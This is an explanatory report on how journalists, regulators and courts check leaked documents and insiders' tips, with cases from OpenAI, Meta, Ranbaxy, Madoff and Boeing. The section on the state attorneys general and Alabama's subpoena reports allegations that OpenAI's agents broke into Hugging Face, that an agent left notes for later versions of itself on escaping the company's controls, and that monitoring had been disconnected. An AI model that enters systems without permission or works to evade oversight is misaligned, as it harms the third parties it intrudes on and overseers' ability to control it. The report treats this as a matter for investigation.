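An email's signature can be checked only on the original message file. Errata Security (2020), a security blog, saved an email as raw source and verified it with a free add-on, and argued that anyone who can print an email as a PDF can also save it this way. Ordinary forwarding strips out the necessary headers, so the source has to send the original as an attachment. The same blog had used the check to settle a dispute in 2016, when the Democratic official Donna Brazile suggested that someone had doctored an email WikiLeaks attributed to her. Fox News' *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence* reported that the signature was valid.

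A failed check shows very little, because some servers add or remove a space in transit, which is enough to break the match, and the domain may have replaced its key since the email was sent. Other servers never sign emails at all. When ProPublica examined emails from Marc Kasowitz, a lawyer for Donald Trump, Kasowitz's firm's server did not use DKIM, so ProPublica relied on ARC, a similar signature that Google had added when the emails arrived in the recipient's Gmail account. Bloomberg (2025) tested thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein and could strongly authenticate only a portion of them, though it found no meaningful evidence of fakery. About 45 percent of the messages from 2013 to 2022 had a valid signature, and the share rose from about 20 percent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020.

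An old public key can still verify emails as long as somebody has kept a copy. *hunter dkim*, a published check of one email to an address Hunter Biden used, relied on a Gmail key that Google had since retired. To end this, the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed in *Ok Google* (2020) that mail providers regularly replace their private keys and publish the old ones. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so victims of leaks could deny that stolen messages were real, as Willison noted in *Ok Google*. A company could also deny a whistleblower's emails, unless someone had verified and recorded them before the key was published.

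Screenshots of chat messages carry no signature that outsiders can check. Workplace chat services do not normally attach one to each message, and a screenshot would not preserve it because it is only a picture. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot that shows no sign of the edit. The reliable copy is on the chat service's servers, where the company controls access. An outsider's best substitute is a second person from the same channel who can say what came just before and after the message.

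### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

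Vox reporter Kelsey Piper then published the papers. One was a separation letter, signed by Kwon, under which staff had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Others were the incorporation documents for the company that holds employees' equity, which gave OpenAI almost unlimited authority to take that equity back. On the last page, Piper found three signatures, all Altman's, dated April 10, 2023.

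Piper had papers and emails from several former employees, so she could compare them with one another. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), OpenAI also apologised for the language and confirmed that it had removed it from its standard exit contract, which showed that the contract had contained it.

The papers established what the terms were and who had signed them. Gizmodo wrote that they also suggested Altman knew about the terms. A signature shows that Altman had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many papers prepared by lawyers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) argues that ignorance is implausible because lawyers would not add such an unusual clause without consulting anyone. The argument is good, but drafts with Altman's comments, or emails between Altman and the lawyers, would be much better evidence. The dates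 are harder for OpenAI to explain. Mowshowitz notes that the company said it had noticed the problem in February, yet exit papers from April 29, signed by its chief operating officer, still had similar language.

The papers did not contradict Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back equity, but they showed that the claim could be true and still misleading. When one former employee refused to sign, OpenAI wrote that anyone who refused would be excluded from future "tender events", when staff of a private company can sell their shares. The employee would have kept the equity but had no obvious way to sell it.

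### Facebook's research and Meta's chatbot rules

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion by photographing her computer screen. The photographs had none of the original files' metadata, but hardly anyone doubted them. Their source was clear because Haugen gave copies to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission and identified herself on television. Facebook also published two of the slide decks itself.

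Haugen's documents were most useful where they could be compared with what Facebook had told others. Facebook had a programme called cross-check, which gave prominent users' posts extra review. The company had told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions". The Wall Street Journal found in the documents that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is about decisions and the second is about users. But Facebook then admitted to the board that its phrase could mislead, and the board concluded that the company had not been "fully forthcoming".

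Jeff Horwitz, who had reported on Haugen's documents for the Journal, later obtained the rules that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had written for its AI chatbots. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* that the rules let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Senator Edward Markey complained in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (2025) that the company left the rules alone until Reuters made them public. By Meta's account, it changed them slightly earlier, after Reuters asked about them but before the article came out.

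Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, so nobody needed to examine its fonts or metadata. The document established what Meta's written rules allowed. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* pointed out that the rules defined what was acceptable, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document could not show how often the chatbots actually had romantic or sensual chats with children. To find that out, an outsider would need to see chat records or test the chatbots.

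### Testing the reply that a document is out of context

A genuine document may be a draft that nobody adopted, or the opinion of one employee whom everyone else thought wrong. A batch of genuine documents can mislead too, because the source chose them. Bloomberg found signs that someone had deleted some of the Epstein emails, and no signature can reveal what was in a missing message. Authenticating part of a batch does not authenticate the rest. Platformer recalled that Russian military intelligence mixed real and forged emails in its 2017 leak from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, and that the real ones made the forgeries seem more credible.

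A company that says a leaked document is out of context may be right. Outsiders can check by asking for the rest of the document, the version that replaced it or the decision that followed. Facebook gave this reply about a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". It published the deck with notes, saying that the figure covered only girls who had reported body image problems. That was correct, and it meant that the share of all girls surveyed was smaller. If half of them had such problems, for example, the figure would be one in six. But Facebook's own researchers had written the slide's headline, and many girls who already felt bad about their bodies did say that Instagram made them feel worse. Their answers alone could not show that Instagram was the cause.

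If the company won't supply the context, an outsider can look for signs of the document's status, such as who approved it, whether it was in force, and whether anyone acted on it. Meta called the examples in its chatbot rules "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025). But Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which makes it very hard to dismiss them as a draft or a minority view. The passages could still have been a mistake that all these people missed, but they were part of the rules Meta was using. Meta also declined to give Reuters the updated document, so outsiders had to rely on the company's statement that it had corrected the rules.

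Comparing a leaked agreement with other companies' practices can help show which of its terms are unusual. An OpenAI representative told a departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book". Piper asked four employment law experts whether that was true, and one called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who writes such agreements told Mowshowitz that tying equity to a non-disparagement clause was mostly standard practice, but that a seven-day deadline to sign was not.

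### How a document can expose its source

The evidence that best authenticates a document can also identify the person who leaked it. A raw email file normally names its recipient. Company systems record who opened or printed a file. A reporter who shows the company a copy to confirm it may reveal which copy was leaked.

In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, showed the US government a leaked National Security Agency report to check that it was real. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The pages also had tiny yellow dots, which many colour printers add to record their serial number and the time of printing. Winner went to prison. Reporters can better protect a source at an AI company by reading passages to the company instead of sending it the file, and by having an outside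 expert examine the original in private.

Retyping a document removes printer dots but not differences in wording. A company that prepares two versions of each of 12 phrases can produce 4,096 distinct copies (2¹²), enough to give every employee of a fairly large lab a different one. A reporter with copies from two people can leave out every phrase that differs, but the phrases that match can still help identify the sources. If the versions were assigned at random, the two copies would agree on about six of the 12 phrases, and publishing those six would narrow the search from 4,096 employees to about 64.

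## How regulators test tips

An insider who leaks documents decides which ones outsiders see. A regulator can demand the rest, question people under oath and punish a company that lies. Insiders usually start this process by giving an authority information about suspected wrongdoing, known as a tip. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors, runs one of the best-known tip programmes. It has no general power over AI safety, so a skipped test at a lab would concern it only if the test mattered to investors, for example because the lab had told them it ran the test.

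### From the form to the award

If a lab tells investors that it finished a ten-day safety test, an engineer who knows that the test stopped after three days can report this on the SEC's website or on a paper form. According to an SEC account of its tips system, filers must name at least one subject, such as a person or a company, and describe the alleged wrongdoing. The SEC form also has questions about whether any authority has already contacted the filer about the matter and whether the filer is the target of a related criminal investigation. A tip can still be true if either answer is yes, but someone who comes forward only after a subpoena arrives may want to shift the blame.

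The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires anyone who wants an award to sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. Filers who want only the programme's extra confidentiality must sign it too, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*. An engineer who wants an award but won't give the SEC their name must file through a lawyer, who must be ready to hand over the signed original, according to the SEC's *Online TCR and Form TCR Supporting Statement* (2025). The declaration discourages lying but does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a person who sincerely misread a log has not committed perjury.

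Enforcement staff then sort the tips, looking for ones that are specific, credible and timely. They probably wouldn't pursue a bare claim that a lab misleads its investors. If a tip includes the date of the investor meeting, the slide that mentioned the test and the folder that holds the log, staff know what to request. They can search the system for other tips about the same company, and they record their research and their decision. They send promising tips to an investigator, or to a team that already has a case open. This sorting favours tips that are easy to check, so staff may reject a true but vague tip and forward a false one that is detailed.

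Investigators can first ask the company and witnesses to cooperate voluntarily. To compel cooperation, they need a formal order of investigation, which lets named staff subpoena documents and take sworn testimony. In the engineer's case, they would want the investor slides, the test log and the messages between the people who prepared both. It helps to read the messages before interviewing the manager who approved the slides, because lying is riskier for a witness who doesn't know what investigators have read. A good insider can make this much faster. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. That person received no money because the SEC had collected none when it decided on the award.

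The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects if their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They must volunteer the information before an authority asks for it. It must also be original, which means it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it. Someone who only passes on a newspaper story gets nothing, but an outsider who works out something new from published figures can qualify. The SEC may reduce an award if the whistleblower delays, partly because evidence becomes harder to get. It cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, and another four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

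An award is good evidence that a tip was useful, though not that every statement in it was true. A refusal is very weak evidence that a tip was false. The SEC refused awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, and its usual reasons include that the enforcement staff never received the information or didn't use it.

### Tips and awards in numbers

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Including all other complaints and referrals, the total was a record 53,753, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts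 total awards since the programme began at more than $2.2 billion.

The SEC's annual report does not give the share of tips that staff checked and found to be true, which is the number an outsider would most like to have. The report's 48 awards and 27,000 tips work out to fewer than one award per 500 tips, but that ratio is not a measure of how many tips were true, because awards often come years after the tips that earned them and a true tip about a small fraud earns nothing. The SEC also has limited staff and filed only 348 enforcement actions of any kind in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), so most tips could not have led to a case even if all of them had been true. In fiscal 2025 it closed 1,095 matters without taking action, Orrick noted, but investigators close cases for lack of evidence, time or legal authority as well as because no wrongdoing occurred.

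### How useful insiders' tips are

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributes 17 percent of detections to employees, 13 percent each to the media and industry regulators, 10 percent to auditors and 7 percent to the SEC. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government often pays the bills and whistleblowers can earn a share of the money it recovers, but 14 percent elsewhere. Rewards probably explain part of this gap, though other differences between healthcare and other industries might also matter.

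The sample came from shareholder lawsuits, and the researchers excluded suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. This made sense for a study of real fraud, but it removed most of the false accusations. If employees had made twice as many accusations and all the extra ones were false, the figure would still have been 17 percent. The sample also leaves out undetected frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same three researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Out of 300 frauds, then, 100 would come to light and employees would expose 17 of those, which is fewer than 6 percent of the total.

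Andrew Call, Gerald Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched federal records of employees' allegations with enforcement actions over false financial statements. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, the average differences were about $93 million in penalties for companies, $56.5 million for employees and 27 months in prison. The researchers adjusted for other features of the cases, but employees may be more likely to report the most blatant frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. The study also leaves out tips that never led to an enforcement action, so it is better evidence of a whistleblower's value in a strong case than of the value of a typical tip.

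*Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases of people defrauding their employers, drawn from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey of its members, which it runs every two years. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, about three times as many as internal audits did. Employees supplied 52 percent of the tips, so employee tips exposed around 22 percent of the cases (0.43 × 0.52). The association accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, which again excludes most false tips. The employer was also usually the victim and had good reason to follow up, whereas an AI lab that broke its own safety rules would be investigating itself.

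Records from employers' hotlines come closer to showing how often tips are wrong, because they include unsubstantiated reports. NAVEX, a company that runs such hotlines, reported that in 2023 the median employer substantiated 45 percent of the reports it investigated. Most of these reports concern matters like harassment or expenses, and the employer decides which are substantiated, so the figure can't be applied to AI safety claims. But it does suggest that an outsider should neither believe nor dismiss a tip just because it came from an insider.

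### Ranbaxy's test dates

Dinesh Thakur was a director at Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic drugs worldwide. In 2004 his boss asked him to find out how far the company had falsified the data it sent to regulators. As Katherine Eban recounted in *Dirty Medicine* (2013), Thakur and his team went through Ranbaxy's products market by market and looked for the data behind each application. Much of it was missing or invented. He resigned in 2005 and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name that August.

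The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in February 2006 and sent the company a warning letter in June. Federal agents searched its New Jersey offices in 2007, and in 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million of it.

Some of the clearest evidence concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. A manufacturer keeps samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, perhaps after three, six and nine months. The subsidiary admitted that Ranbaxy had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days, when they should have been months apart. An investigator could find this without trusting Thakur, by comparing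 the dates in the company's reports with the laboratory's own records.

A guilty plea is extremely strong evidence, but this one covered only particular drugs from two factories, not everything Thakur had alleged. It also came almost eight years after his first letter. During that time, patients kept taking Ranbaxy's drugs and the FDA kept approving new ones, including its version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor in 2011. Even a detailed tip that proves largely correct can therefore take most of a decade to confirm.

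### Madoff's missing options

Harry Markopolos was an outsider who worked for a Boston investment firm. The firm wanted to match the returns of Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, and Markopolos concluded that those returns were impossible. He wrote to the SEC several times, starting in 2000. His best-known submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud* (2005), listed about 30 warning signs.

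Madoff said that he bought shares in large companies and protected them with options on the S&P 100, an index of such companies. These options gain value when the index falls. One contract covers 100 times the index, which then stood at around 570, so each could protect about $57,000 of shares:

$20 billion ÷ (100 × $570) ≈ 350,000 contracts

Markopolos assumed that Madoff managed at least $20 billion, and pointed out that protecting that much would take more contracts than existed on the exchange. Madoff's returns also looked too smooth, with only seven losing months in about fourteen and a half years.

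Madoff could have answered the options argument by saying that he bought his options privately from banks. Markopolos argued that this would have cost too much. But the SEC could have settled the question by asking the banks whether they had sold him options, or by asking the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares on behalf of brokers, what was in Madoff's account.

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never properly checked his trades with an independent party, according to *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), a report by the agency's inspector general, David Kotz. In one examination, staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. In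 2006 Madoff gave investigators his Depository Trust account number and expected them to catch him within days, but they didn't follow it up. Records that Kotz later obtained showed that on one day in January 2005 the account held less than $18 million in S&P 100 shares, while Madoff's statements to a single client showed about $2.5 billion.

Some of the SEC's lawyers had discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee of Madoff nor an investor. They were right that he lacked inside knowledge and might have wanted a reward or an advantage over a competitor, but neither point affected whether his arithmetic was correct. Thakur's tip mattered because he knew which records to look for, and Markopolos's because anyone could check it. Both depended on officials examining evidence other than the accused company's explanation. Madoff's fraud ended in December 2008, when he ran out of money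 and confessed to his sons.

### The attorneys general write to OpenAI

On August 3, 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including any complaints about the safeguards on its tests, and warned that courts could penalise the company for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against anyone at the company for protected whistleblowing, and asked it to stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in.

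A demand like this can matter a lot, since companies routinely delete old chat messages and logs. But it does not force OpenAI to hand anything over, and it adds no evidence. The attorneys general took several of their most serious claims from a Reuters report that relied on people familiar with OpenAI. One was that an agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. Fifteen signatures make that claim look better supported, but it still rests on Reuters's sources.

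### Alabama's subpoena

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated August 20, ordered OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 10 a.m. on September 14. The office announced the investigation on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The legal basis is a state law against deceptive business practices, so Alabama is looking for a breach of consumer law rather than of any rule on AI testing. OpenAI's answers to many of the requests could still confirm or refute what insiders had told reporters.

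| Requests | What Alabama wants | What the answers could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Everyone involved, and every system and account the agents touched | Who was in a position to know, and how far the agents got |
| 2 and 4 | Documents on the break-in and on how OpenAI learned of it | Whether OpenAI failed to notice for about a week |
| 5, 6 and 14 | The safeguards on the test, and the policies for all such tests | Whether tests ran with monitoring disconnected |
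| 7 and 16 | Material on the unreleased model and on other tests of advanced hacking | What OpenAI knew about the danger beforehand |
| 8 and 9 | The names of staff who raised concerns about any model testing, and the related documents | Whether staff had warned managers |
| 10 | Documents showing the damage | How much harm the break-in caused |
| 11, 12 and 15 | Other cases of models using people's credentials or entering systems without permission | Whether July was the first time |
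| 13 | The notes that an agent reportedly left for later versions of itself | Whether the notes exist, and what OpenAI did about them |

Request 13 is the easiest to judge. If OpenAI produces the notes, with dates and the name of the system that held them, the claim will no longer depend on unnamed sources. The claim that OpenAI took a week to notice the unauthorised activity is also easy to test, by comparing the time of the first unauthorised action with the time of the first internal message about it. The answers on monitoring may be harder to interpret. The attorneys general wrote only that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in earlier tests. They did not say whether an employee or a model did it, and an employee might have had a good reason.

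Alabama has also asked for much of the information that reporters struggle to get when they authenticate a leak. OpenAI must supply every draft of a document along with the final version, and each file's metadata. The state also wants a hash of each file, which can reveal changes made after OpenAI's lawyers processed the file but not earlier ones.

The subpoena is even more useful for claims that something didn't happen. If OpenAI has no documents on a subject, it must say so. If somebody destroyed a document, the company must say who did it, when and why. It must also list any search terms it used, so Alabama can see whether the search was too narrow to find the record of a warning or a review. The person responsible for the response must swear that the search was diligent and complete, that the documents are authentic, and that the company has withheld nothing except what legal privilege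 protects. The oath gives that person a strong reason to be careful, but OpenAI's own people still do the searching, and a signer can honestly swear to a search that missed something.

OpenAI could also object that parts of the subpoena are too broad. The Supreme Court's *Morton Salt* ruling gives agencies wide powers to investigate, but it requires their demands to be reasonably relevant and not too indefinite. Request 7 covers "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which could include most of a large team's work. Disputes over scope can go on for months, and a narrower request for the test plan, the alerts and the first week of messages might have produced the most important evidence sooner.

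### A list of everyone who complained

In Request 8, Alabama tells OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing. The request has no start date and isn't limited to the July test. "Identify" means giving each person's current contact details, including a home or business address, a phone number and an email address.

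Investigators have good reason to want the names, because without them the state would have to rely on documents that OpenAI selected. A person who warned a manager in May can describe the reply and point to messages that the search missed. A dated warning would also be strong evidence that the company knew of the risk.

Because OpenAI has to draw up the list, its lawyers would collect in one place the names of critics whom only their own managers may have known about until then. Anyone trying to find a reporter's source could start with that list, since people who talk to the press have often complained internally first. The subpoena contains no promise to keep the names confidential and no requirement that OpenAI ask the people concerned. An engineer deciding whether to put a worry in writing might reasonably say nothing or mention it only in conversation, leaving no record for the next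 investigator. Bullock and Arnold point out that employees often see wrongdoing well before the government does but keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

Seventeen days earlier, Alabama had signed the letter demanding protection for whistleblowers. It could have reduced the risk by asking for the complaints with codes in place of names, leaving the key to the codes with an independent lawyer, and inviting staff to contact investigators directly, so that each person could decide whether to come forward. This would have been slower, and some useful witnesses would have stayed silent, but other staff would have had less reason to stop writing down their concerns.

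### What the demands have produced

In their letter, the attorneys general only asked OpenAI to keep documents, but Alabama reused several of the letter's categories almost word for word in the subpoena.

Two days after the subpoena's deadline, Katherine Robertson, the state's chief counsel, told CBS News that Alabama had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Her statement does not show whether the company had sent most of the material or almost none. OpenAI might have been refusing, negotiating over the scope or delivering documents in stages, as companies often do with large requests. Robertson was also the Republican nominee for attorney general at the time and had a political reason to sound tough on a technology company.

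She said the state would establish what happened before deciding whether to take legal action. Investigators often keep what they collect private until that decision, so Alabama could confirm an insider's claim months before anyone else learns of it. In the meantime, outsiders could ask the state whether OpenAI has returned the sworn statement that its search was complete.

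## How courts test insiders' accounts in securities fraud cases

Regulators can demand a company's files on suspicion, but investors who sue for fraud must make a detailed case before they see any. Much of that case often comes from confidential witnesses, former employees whom the investors' lawyers do not name. American courts have developed several tests for deciding how far to trust these witnesses without knowing who they are.

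Securities fraud suits are about whether a company misled its investors, so an unsafe company that told them nothing false or misleading has not committed securities fraud. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, a false or misleading statement must concern something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The speaker must also have known that the statement was false or been reckless, which *Makor Issues and Rights v. Tellabs Incorporated* defines as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" when the danger was known or obvious. An engineer's account of a skipped safety test therefore helps the investors' case only if the lab gave them a different impression.

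### Particulars before files

In most American civil suits, the plaintiff files a complaint and the two sides then exchange evidence, a stage called discovery. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to reach discovery. Companies had complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell, then used the cost of discovery to force a settlement.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–4*, investors who sue must specify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. If an allegation rests on belief, they must give all the facts behind that belief. They also need facts that support a "strong inference" that the speaker had the required state of mind. These requirements can make complaints very long. In *College Retirement Equities Fund, et al. v. The Boeing Company, et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern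 District of Illinois says that investors suing over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft accuse Boeing and its executives of making 341 false or misleading statements.

If the company asks the judge to dismiss the complaint, discovery stops until the judge rules. The judge can make an exception to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice, and the company must keep all relevant documents in the meantime. Syfert's *Medhekar v. United States Dist. Court for the N. Dist. of California* describes a ruling that even the routine disclosures at the start of a lawsuit must wait, because judges should assess a complaint on what the investors already know.

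The best evidence of what an executive knew is usually in the company's messages, but investors cannot read those until they have shown in some detail what the executive knew. Their lawyers therefore hire investigators to call former employees. *Balancing the Scales*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, calls confidential informants "indispensable" in these cases. The firm makes money from such suits, but few of them seem likely to get past this stage without insiders.

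### Three tests for an unnamed witness

In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), shareholders of the clothing chain AnnTaylor claimed that it had misled them about old inventory it could not sell at full price. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that the shareholders did not have to name their sources if they described them well enough to make it probable that someone in that position would have the information. A reporter also asks whether a source was in a position to know, but can call a former colleague to check the job title, while the judge has only the description that the investors' lawyers wrote.

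The Supreme Court dealt with intent to deceive in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007). Shareholders accused Tellabs, a maker of fibre-optic equipment, of misleading them about demand for its products, citing more than 20 anonymous sources, according to Quimbee's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs, Inc*. The Court held 8–1 that judges must consider all the allegations together and compare the explanations for them, Gibson Dunn (2007) reported. The inference that the speaker meant to deceive must be "cogent" and at least as compelling as any innocent one. An equally compelling inference is enough for investors to reach discovery but not to win at trial.

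About five weeks later, Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook used *Tellabs* to argue that judges should give unnamed witnesses much less weight. The case was *Steelworkers Pension v. Baxter Int'l Inc*, which lawyers know as *Higginbotham v. Baxter*. Managers at the Brazilian subsidiary of Baxter, a medical company, had invented sales, and investors cited five confidential witnesses to show that headquarters knew. The investors' lawyers said they would never reveal the names. Easterbrook replied that the witnesses might have grudges or be lying, or "Perhaps they don't even exist." He reasoned that a judge who knows nothing about a source cannot compare the source's story with an innocent explanation, so the discount should usually be "steep".

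He also argued that anonymity protects the witness very little. If the judge lets the suit proceed, the company is entitled to learn who has relevant evidence, so an engineer who talks to an investor's lawyer should expect the lab to find out eventually. But if the judge dismisses it, the engineer's name may never come out, and even a year's delay gives the engineer time to find another job.

Easterbrook wrote that judges should discount confidential witnesses' accounts rather than ignore them, so a critic on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2007) overstated the ruling by accusing the court of using *Tellabs* to eliminate such witnesses. A better objection is that judges are supposed to assume at this stage that the facts in a complaint are true, and he doubted them because the sources were unnamed. When *Tellabs* came back to the same appeals court in January 2008, the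 court took a softer line and let the suit proceed because the sources were numerous and their jobs would have given them first-hand knowledge.

Easterbrook's objection to the dates in the Baxter case is much harder to answer. Baxter filed the disputed quarterly report on May 10, 2004. In the first half of May, one witness supposedly told the finance chief about the fraud, but this could have been after the filing. Even a judge who believed the witness could not conclude that Baxter knew its figures were false when it published them.

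### The witness who disowned the account

Boeing planned to fly its 787 Dreamliner for the first time on June 30, 2009. The wings failed a stress test on April 21 and another in May, according to Quimbee's *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Co*, but the company kept making optimistic statements. It postponed the flight a week before that date, and investors sued.

Judge Suzanne Conlon let investors' securities fraud suit against Boeing proceed because of a confidential witness whom their lawyers described as a well-placed Boeing insider. The lawyers then had to give Boeing his name. When Boeing's lawyers questioned him, he denied what the complaint attributed to him. He had never worked for Boeing, had no inside documents and had not spoken to the investors' lawyers, according to *Securities Fraud Suit Collapses Under the Weight of the Truth* (2011), published by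 the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. The investors' lawyers said he was lying, he said their investigators were, and Conlon dismissed the case.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit against Boeing in 2013 and criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for giving "confident assurances" about a source none of them had met. Their investigator had admitted that she could not verify what the source told her. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit Remands for Possible Rule 11 Sanction on Counsel* (2013) advised lawyers that they might have to talk to such witnesses themselves. A judge later sanctioned the plaintiffs' law firm, Robbins Geller, which paid Boeing an undisclosed sum to settle its claim for legal costs, according to Law360's *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. Boeing Company, The et al*.

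A witness who takes back a story may have told the truth the first time, and people who work in the aircraft industry have good reason not to testify against Boeing. But this witness's employer was a matter of record, and one phone call could have exposed the mistake about where he worked. The complaint had survived because its description of him was impressive, which is a serious weakness of the *Novak* test.

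The wings had failed and the flight was late, but the investors lost because they couldn't show that anyone who made the optimistic statements knew at the time that the optimism was unfounded.

### A weak statement and a strong one

Suppose a lab tells investors on May 20 that it completed every test its safety framework required before releasing a model. Investors sue, relying on a former evaluator. Their complaint might contain this:

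> Confidential Witness 1, a former member of the safety organisation, states that testing was rushed, that management knew this, and that the company cared more about launch dates than safety.

Or it might contain this:

> Confidential Witness 1 worked from January to August on the team that tests models for hacking ability, and ran the test at issue. The safety framework required the test to run for ten days. On May 12, after three days, the head of evaluations told the witness to stop. On May 14, the witness heard the head of evaluations tell the chief executive that the test was unfinished. The witness's team did not resume the test before the release on May 19.

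The first version fails *Novak* because a member of the "safety organisation" might have worked on something else. It also fails *Tellabs* because staff complain about rushed launches even at companies that finish all their tests, so the innocent explanation is at least as good and probably better.

In the second version, the person who ran the test would know when it stopped, and someone at the meeting would know what the chief executive heard. The last sentence covers only the witness's own team, because another team might have finished the test, and the chief executive might have heard on May 18 that someone had. But the investors' explanation only has to be as plausible as these alternatives, and it probably is.

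A judge who follows *Higginbotham* might still reject the second version. Suppose the odds that the chief executive knowingly misled investors start at 1 to 4, and the account is five times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 5 to 4, which is enough. If the judge lowers that factor from five to two because the witness is anonymous, the odds reach only 1 to 2 and the case ends. Judges don't do this calculation, but it shows why the size of the discount matters. A second witness from the meeting, or the calendar entry for it, could raise the odds enough for the case to continue.

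The dates matter just as much. If the meeting took place on May 21, the account doesn't show what the chief executive knew on May 20. To avoid the mistake in the Boeing case, the lawyers should meet the witness, check a payslip and have the witness confirm the paragraph in writing before they file it.

### SolarWinds' messages and its Security Statement

The SEC can demand documents before it sues, so it can start a case with internal messages that private investors would have to wait for. It did this against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used in 2020 to reach its customers. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described its access controls and password rules. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, and compared that statement with what staff had written privately. An engineer had called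 the company's remote access "not very secure" in a 2018 presentation, and Brown had written that year that the company's security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state".

Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled in July 2024 on which claims could proceed. Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, set out the results:

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement's claims about passwords and access | Could proceed | The SEC had alleged a substantial gap between the statement and what the company did |
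| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | They were puffery, too vague to mislead an investor |
| The company's first reports of the attack | Dismissed | It was still investigating, and the SEC was relying on hindsight |
| Accounting controls | Dismissed | The rule covers financial transactions, not network security |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | Dismissed | Two misclassified incidents did not prove a systemic failure |

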